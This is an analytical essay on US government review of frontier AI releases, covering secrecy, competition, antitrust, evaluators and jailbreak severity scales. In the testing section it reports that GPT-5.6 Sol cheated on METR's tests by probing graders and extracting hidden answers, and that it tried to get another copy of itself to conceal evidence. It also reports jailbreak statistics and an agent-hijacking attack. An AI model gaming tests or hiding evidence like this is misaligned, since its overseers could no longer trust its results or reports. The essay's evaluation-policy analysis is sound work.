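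Secrecy also protects the companies that take part. A developer might share less with officials if those officials could publish its customer list. A public list of everyone with early access would show thieves whom to target, and outsiders had already gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day.

These are weak reasons for keeping the whole framework secret. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

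The government's legal grounds are also questionable. It relies partly on a FOIA exemption that covers only properly classified information, yet the official who spoke in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or the official may have been imprecise. The government also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, which seems ill-suited to a finished procedure that officials had previewed for several companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds. A judge could read the seven pages in private and order officials to release the harmless parts.

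### Which parts need to stay secret

Export controls have long combined public rules with secret methods. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that officials published the encryption key length or computer performance that required a licence but kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar public screen for AI models.

The comparison is imperfect, because a company that shortened an encryption key to avoid the rule made a weaker product, whereas one that trained its model to fail a few known tasks would not. This is a good reason to hide the tasks and the pass mark, but not the general kinds of capability that lead to a review. OpenAI already publishes its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and UK AISI publishes how many steps of a simulated network attack each model completes, so an attacker would learn little more from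 a sentence saying that the NSA looks for similar skills.

Findings about a particular model need to stay secret for a while. If officials had described Amazon's method before Anthropic trained its new filter, they would have shown people how to get around the old one. Once the developer has fixed a fault, there is much less reason to hide it. Until then, officials could publish a hash of their written finding, as Anthropic does with software flaws.

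Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is less clear-cut. Anthropic named its eleven launch partners in April, so naming large companies is evidently tolerable, but a small water utility might have good reason to stay off a public list. Officials could withhold the utility's name and still publish how many organisations they had approved, what applicants must show and the possible grounds for rejection.

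Deadlines do not need to be secret. Trump has already published the 30-day maximum for the first stage, so an attacker would gain nothing from knowing how long the partner stage could last. The White House has also announced dates for another voluntary programme, the safety accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December it said the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

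The possible grounds for asking a developer to wait, and the way to contest the request, can also be public. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of fixed length, with written reasons. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Some people would find that default too permissive for a dangerous model, but to argue the point with the administration, they would need to know its present rule.

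Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still evolving. Anthropic's policy has evolved too, but the company publishes each version with a number and a date, which is how people noticed in February that the promise to pause had disappeared.

De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The entry for GPT-5.6 could have recorded about a month of early access for officials, a 13-day preview for around 20 companies and then general release. Attackers would have learned nothing new from it, because OpenAI and the press had already made those details public. The entry would have added the government's own public account of a decision that officials still describe as entirely OpenAI's.

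## What restrictions do to competition

A developer loses sales while it waits for a review. Its rivals can pick up some of those sales, unless they fear that officials will treat them the same way. Customers with early access get a head start over competitors without it. Smaller developers and those that publish open weights gain if buyers start looking for models that nobody can withdraw, but they lose if the largest companies shape the rules. Figures on how long each review took would help people estimate its cost. For now, they have to piece that together from company accounts, a share prospectus and spending data from a few platforms.

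### What a delay costs

A preview before general sales can shorten the time a developer has to sell the best model before a rival overtakes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the median time at the top of its capabilities index was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Suppose a developer could start selling the world's best model on 1 March, and a rival will release a better one 49 days later, on 19 April. If the developer begins with a 13-day preview, general sales start on 14 March, and it has 36 days left before the rival's release.

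The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a company of Anthropic's size would lose about $18 million in sales for each day of delay. The 10% is an assumption, and the last column of the table changes in proportion to it.

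| Limit | Length | Share of a seven-week lead | Days of lead left | Revenue lost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | 27% | 36 | $240 million |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | 18 days | 37% | 31 | $330 million |
| Government access before partners, at its maximum | 30 days | 61% | 19 | $550 million |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, at its minimum | 42 days | 86% | 7 | $770 million |

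The table compares only how long the four limits lasted, but they also had different effects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the pretraining delay left Anthropic's current models available, so any harm to the company will come months later, when the next model is due. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". The 30-day window might not slow a developer at all if it would have spent that month testing the model anyway. The order on Fable 5 was more disruptive per day than the other three limits because it interrupted work that customers had already begun.

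A place at the top of an index is also worth less than it appears from the table, because customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as capability. Several executives of large American companies told Axios in March that they did not want to commit to one model while the technology was changing so fast, according to *The AI spending flip* (2026). A developer that arrives late can therefore still win their business, though it can lose it just as easily. The median lead was seven weeks, so half the leads were no longer than that, and a 30-day wait could have eliminated the shortest of them.

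The most important omission is whether the rival must also wait. If it must wait 30 days too, it releases its model on 19 May, and the first developer still has the best model for the full seven weeks. Both companies sell their new models a month later than they wanted to, but neither gains on the other. A company restricted alone loses both sales and competitive position, which is why developers object much more to being singled out than to waiting.

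### Fable 5 and its customers

No published figure appears to show how many customers Anthropic lost during the Fable 5 suspension. Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* explains that the loss can't be determined from total revenue, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short for many businesses to come to depend on it, and the revenue estimates before and after the suspension were about ten weeks apart.

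The prospectus that Anthropic published in October, before it sold shares to the public, does not help much either, because customer spending was growing so fast that a bad fortnight in June would not show. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, even after allowing for those who had left or cut back.

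Monthly data from Ramp, a corporate card company, are a little more useful. Developers charge business customers mostly by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Ramp's customers spent 42 per cent more on tokens in July, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from work postponed while Fable 5 was unavailable, but OpenAI also put GPT-5.6 on general release that month. Spending on Anthropic's models fell by 13 per cent in September, but Fable 5 had been back for more than two months by then. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on other things, including unpopular models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

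Anthropic, which the government had shut out of its own market, did better over the year than its main competitor, OpenAI. By October, 44.8 per cent of the firms on Ramp were paying Anthropic, up from 16.6 per cent a year before, while OpenAI's share was unchanged at 40.6 per cent. The 18-day suspension did no lasting damage that is visible in these figures. A longer one could have, because about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who paid by use. Subscribers keep paying through a short interruption, but income from use stops at once, and a programmer who has finished a job with another model won't pay Anthropic to do it again.

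Anthropic warned investors that the government might take similar action again and that the company's reputation with customers and partners could suffer whatever the outcome (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It warned more specifically that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so neither warning is evidence that customers have left.

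When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the news was "hugely bearish" for AI companies, because delays to their most valuable products would make the companies worth less. Five months later, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest public offering on record. Restrictions may still have lowered the price, but they clearly did not deter investors.

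The order may have held back Anthropic's rivals too. Four days later, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions. OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 the following week. By contrast, when a company restricts its own model, its rivals can carry on as before without fear.

### Google's autumn

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back new models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places it third on an independent index of model quality, just behind larger and slower models. Neon costs 25 per cent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the French financial report *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (Zonebourse, 2026). At the end of the month, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, spent more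 in a day on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received only about a quarter of their combined spending on the two companies.

EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) cautions that the OpenRouter figures cover one platform, not the whole industry. For large companies, by contrast, Zonebourse cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of spending on models through APIs at 55 per cent and Google's at 9 per cent.

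Anthropic's pause on general releases was probably not the main reason for Google's gain, since a cheaper and better product from Google is enough to explain it. Customers did not know about the pause until 30 November, after the shift had happened, and they could still buy every model Anthropic had on sale. But Amodei says the pause delayed some launches, and one of the delayed models might have competed with Neon.

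According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its models could help build their own successors. If so, the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted a month later slows work on which the company says its future depends. Although the wait is short, it probably puts Anthropic at some disadvantage.

### Foreign customers and Chinese developers

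During the Fable 5 suspension, Fortune predicted that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries, although it said only China had good ones and Europe had "no real answer".

Use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter rose sharply around the time of the order. Axios linked the rise to customers trying to cut costs. Later in the year, about two thirds of OpenRouter traffic went to Chinese models, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish report. DeepSeek's leading model handled 100 trillion tokens in one week, compared with 6.55 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5.

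Those numbers exaggerate the commercial threat because they measure words, not revenue. DeepSeek's model cost about $0.65 per million tokens of output, while Google charged $15 for Neon. The same money bought about 23 times as much text from DeepSeek. That price gap would attract customers even if the American government had never restricted anything, so the traffic is weak evidence that customers fear another order.

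Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. It cannot have trained such a model in the five weeks between the order and the release, and nothing in the public record suggests that the order changed its plans. Even so, by mid-July a foreign company that had lost access to Fable 5 could download and keep a strong model.

A short delay matters less against Chinese rivals than against American ones. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are six to 12 months ahead of the leading Chinese ones, according to NTN24's *Anthropic frena seis semanas el desarrollo de sus nuevos modelos de IA*. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead, but a far larger share of any lead over another American company. Sacks's warning that restrictions will let China win the AI race is therefore a weak objection to a single six-week delay, but a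 much stronger one if officials add a few weeks to every release.

### Who gets the model first

Anthropic chose the first partners in Project Glasswing itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was deciding which organisations could use new models through Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with the messages about cleared partners that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy.

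Whoever draws up such a list also gives some companies in other industries an advantage over their competitors. From April, JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to search its software for flaws, while a smaller bank competing for the same customers could not. If criminals broke into the smaller bank through a flaw of the kind Mythos Preview finds, some of its customers would move to JPMorganChase. A security company on the list can tell buyers that it has used the most powerful model available, and its staff have months to learn to use it well.

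The value of early access depends on what early users may do with the model and for how long. Glasswing partners had nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, but Anthropic gave them the model for defensive work, so they were not supposed to build new products with it. GPT-5.6 could help with almost any office task, and an early customer might have used it to finish a product ahead of a competitor, but early access lasted only 13 days. A long preview of a general-purpose model would distort competition far more than either of these did.

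Starting with large companies makes sense for security, because a fix to Windows or Chrome protects more people than a fix to a program with a thousand users. The partners were not simply Anthropic's allies. Google got Mythos Preview on the first day even though it competes directly with Anthropic. Amazon, another launch partner, has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune, but its researchers found the weakness that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

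Foreign firms were at a particular disadvantage. The list Lutnick approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June included only American companies and federal agencies, so a German bank had to wait while its American competitors resumed using the model.

Public complaints from firms left out of a preview are hard to find. A firm that hopes to be on the next list has good reason not to criticise the people who write it. Legion LegalTech did go to court, but it had lost a model it was already using. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Officials could remove some of the unfairness without publishing any names by allowing direct competitors, such as large banks, to qualify on the same day.

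### Do large companies want rules to keep others out?

Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks had compared the regulator Amodei wants to a DMV, the state office where American drivers queue for their licences. The joke reflects an old charge against big companies that ask for regulation, which is that the rules hurt their smaller rivals more. Suppose the paperwork for a new rule costs $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of sales for a company that sells $60 billion a year, but a fifth of sales for a start-up that sells $100 million. The big company could then support the rule in the name of safety while the cost drove smaller rivals out of business.

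Others make milder versions of the charge. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety work as part of a narrative that "reinforces its market position". According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the organisations that asked the White House to publish its review framework argued that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because only the few companies that have seen the rules can prepare for them.

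Amodei replied to his critics on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a gift to incumbents, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because a rule's effect depends on what it contains. Anthropic, he said, tries "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. The company also points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them, according to Lawfare. For instance, a small company that builds on a large developer's model may still have to answer its customers' questions about compliance, even if the law does not cover it.

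The details of a proposal can suggest the motive behind it, though nobody can observe a motive directly. A company that mainly wanted to shut out rivals would ask for rules with high fixed costs and no exemptions, and resist any rule that could stop its own products. It would also prefer rules that burden companies trying to catch up more than they burden the leader.

Anthropic's proposals for a statute do fairly well on these tests. They exempt most small developers and would let officials block Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic has begun to follow some of them before other companies are required to. The proposed wait before a model may help build its successor would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it should slow the leading company more than one several months behind.

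Anthropic's June proposal could still restrict new competitors, because it also covered any company that trains a sufficiently large model and spends more than $1 billion on AI research, whatever its revenue. That would include a well-funded newcomer that had not yet made a sale, and such newcomers are the most likely to threaten the leaders. There is a safety reason to include them, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on how much it earns. Amodei has also urged Congress to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese developers more directly than any rule on releases. He says this would protect national security, and he may be right, but Anthropic would also benefit.

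The charge does not convincingly explain Anthropic's legislative proposals. It is more convincing when applied to the way officials have worked with the largest developers since June, because a secret framework gives an advantage to the few companies that have seen it, whether or not anyone intended that. Open-weight developers have had little part in the talks, but the reported exemption for their models may benefit them more than taking part would.

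### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

When a company holds back a dangerous model, everyone who might have been attacked benefits, but the company alone bears the loss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. If two developers with equally good models both wait six weeks, neither falls behind. If only one waits, the other has the market to itself. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release, even if they would both have preferred to wait together.

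Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. The delay came just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he said that Anthropic had arguably passed up the chance to have that moment itself. The race began anyway, and OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI among the businesses on Ramp but has never caught up with it among the general public.

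Developers could agree to delay their releases together, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell as illegal without examining whether it did harm in practice. A promise among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release nothing before January could look a lot like such an agreement, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from.

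A safety motive might not make an agreement between AI developers to restrict releases legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow an industry to decide for itself that competition is bad for the public, and that anyone who thinks so must persuade Congress. An official's private approval would not be enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court said that oil companies were not exempt from the law even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

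The developers can still cooperate in many ways. Courts weigh the benefits of genuine technical standards against their effect on competition, so shared methods for testing safeguards are legally much safer than a shared release date. Each company may also delay its own model, announce the delay and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November. A chief executive who said publicly that his company would wait if its rivals did would take a greater legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted them.

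Companies may also lobby together for a law that restrains them all, since the First Amendment protects their right to petition the government. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. They would have had less need to ask if they could lawfully have agreed on a date among themselves.

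Congress could exempt a joint delay from the Sherman Act, though the Defense Production Act might already protect one in narrow circumstances. The act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement for national defence that officials have approved and supervise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement during the covid pandemic so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Officials would have to show that slowing the release of AI models counts as national defence, which is less obvious than it was for masks and ventilators. They would also have to keep the largest developers from using their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers, the kind of cartel that Zuckerberg warned against in September.

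## Who can judge whether a model is safe enough

Even if Congress let developers delay releases together, someone would have to decide when their models were safe enough to release. That decision involves a technical judgement about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and a public judgement about how much risk people should accept in return for the model's benefits.

Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a model would help defenders repair 5,000 serious software flaws but add a 1 in 200 chance of an attack that closes dozens of hospitals for a week. The experts could still disagree about whether to release it. A programmer with a backlog of flaws might accept that risk, while a hospital patient might not. More testing could improve the estimate of the odds, but it could not settle whose view should count.

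Professional model testers are best placed to judge how dangerous a model is. Officials who answer to voters, or a legislature that sets limits in advance, are better suited to decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people at risk have no say in what a company sells. In practice, developers usually make both judgements. When the Commerce Department took over both for Fable 5, it published no technical finding, so outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed with it about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

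### What tests can measure

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before the June preview. It tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model's cheating made this difficult. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to learn about the tests that METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

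METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

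None of the three methods is obviously correct. An attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules, which is a reason to give the model some credit for cheating. But a model that copies an answer from a hidden file has not shown that it can do the job without that file.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This independent judgement depended partly on the developer's own data, because METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied as well as on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

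OpenAI was also uncertain about the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level, which it confirmed weeks later. If it had waited for a firm result before pausing some internal work, it would have been running a possibly Critical model without the stronger controls.

Results also depend on how testers set up the model. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and only asked them questions. Newer models can work for hours with software tools, so the choice of tools, time limit and instructions matters more. METR thinks even the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

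OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability. The results show what someone with stolen weights or a universal jailbreak might achieve, but not what an ordinary customer would get. Such tests can also be dangerous. Two of OpenAI's outside testing partners found incidents in which models had gone beyond a test's intended boundaries.

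Testers can measure safeguards separately. In July, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

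This is good evidence that some safeguards are much stronger than others, but weaker evidence that the best ones are strong enough, because a skilled attacker may know unpublished techniques. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 after Anthropic added its new filter, so the result does not establish how good the safeguards were in June.

A model that hides its behaviour would be even harder to test. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Testers cannot check this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

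### From a result to a decision

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical cyber level, and the White House still asked for a limit. OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level, then prepared to offer the public a version with safeguards within days. A rule that more capable models get tighter limits would not have predicted either decision. The strength of the safeguards, the choice of early users and the wishes of officials also mattered.

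The other models available to an attacker also matter. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model can switch to another. Withholding a well-guarded model achieves little if an attacker can jailbreak an equally capable one for $58, but it may achieve a lot if the withheld model is far more capable than anything else on the market.

An agency that set a fixed threshold would still need to use judgement. If it reviewed every model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not be reviewed under METR's standard method, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. It would be reviewed if the agency used the top of the estimate's range, 40 hours, or left out the cheating attempts. The agency would have to choose a method in advance and decide whether a doubtful result counts for or against the developer. Testers can explain what each choice implies, but how cautious to be is a public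 judgement.

### Comparing the evaluators

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access to the model | Independence | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own model best | Complete, including weights and training records | Earn money from its release | Owners, and regulators where a law applies |
| US agencies, mainly CAISI and the NSA | Security testing and secret knowledge of threats | Early versions, some with few safeguards, by agreement | No sales to protect, but the government also uses the models | The president and Congress |
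| UK AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks and tests of safeguards | Whatever developers agree to share | No sales to protect | British ministers and Parliament |
| Non-profits such as METR | Particular risks, such as models that deceive their developers | Set by contract | Developers choose them and can redact some findings | Their boards and funders |
| Commercial auditors such as Accenture | Model testing and corporate controls | Set by contract | Paid by the developer | Mainly their clients |

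Government testers have found problems that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first, but the staff combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

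UK AISI can provide a second opinion from outside the American government. Its technical findings are as useful to American officials as to British ones, but British ministers have no standing to decide how much risk Americans should accept.

Non-profits have been willing to disagree with a developer in public. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included an assessment of the dangers of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought Anthropic's survey of how people used the model revealed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants and poorly designed questions. METR could not make Anthropic act on this criticism.

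Developers may also control what a non-profit can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR handled this problem well in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by telling readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

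Another limit is that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It adds that their results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards. These problems remain despite new funding and large planned investments. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

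Of these candidates, CAISI is the best placed to make the technical judgement for the United States, because it can test unreleased models from several companies and has nothing to sell. Its main weakness is that it belongs to the same department that imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so people outside government need to see its findings. UK AISI and the non-profits could then check them.

### A scale for jailbreaks

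Part of the argument over Fable 5 was about how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone acts. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

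| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | Even experts can work much faster |
| Breadth | The method works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

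If the capability gain is zero, reviewers rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the method.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

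On Anthropic's account, the method Amazon's researchers reported would also score very low, since weaker models found the same flaws. By contrast, a short public prompt that made Fable 5 find and exploit unknown flaws in many kinds of software would score highly on all four dimensions. Officials who thought the Amazon method had unlocked a cyber weapon would have given it a much higher score for capability gain than Anthropic did. But CAISI could then have tested the specific point in dispute, which was whether weaker models could do the same work.

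The scale suits Anthropic's side of that dispute because it gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models can do. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but a poor measure of the total danger. If a careless developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the scale treats jailbreaks of every other model as less serious, even though the public is less safe.

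Anthropic's draft had not become an agreed standard by 4 December. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar proposal with four scores from zero to three. The Forum advised people not to rely on the proposal yet and invited comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write the proposal.

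Even a shared severity scale would not settle how to respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it has not proposed a level at which officials should withdraw a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can look for things that outside testers cannot see, such as warnings from staff or a monitoring system that misses bad behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them, but on present evidence Anthropic has gone further.

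On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they contain. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

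Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, which include financial independence from the company. Accenture's evaluation work is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This rule is reasonable because a firm that might lose other work has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding are not settled, and it has discussed trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

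OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

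In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these projects are useful but much narrower than the access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and none is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

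The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In March, however, a single METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. A small team can therefore find weaknesses in a system, but it would struggle to show that none remain.

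Bringing in more outsiders also gives attackers more places to look for secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

None of the announced arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release. But in a second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to do in early 2027, Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions and might discover that OpenAI had released a model despite a bad result.

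### The White House accord

OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Trump signed the one-page accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

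The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended break-ins. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment, and a committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

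The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under it, the government does not appoint the auditors and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees this as a shift from the government reviews Trump set up in June towards corporate self-policing.

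On 3 December, officials and the companies also set dates for other steps. By 31 December, when the auditors are due, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will introduce its controls, CNA reports. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards are due. Auditors may start work a month before the standards are ready. They could look for obvious failures then, but without agreed standards they would find it harder to say whether a company had done enough.

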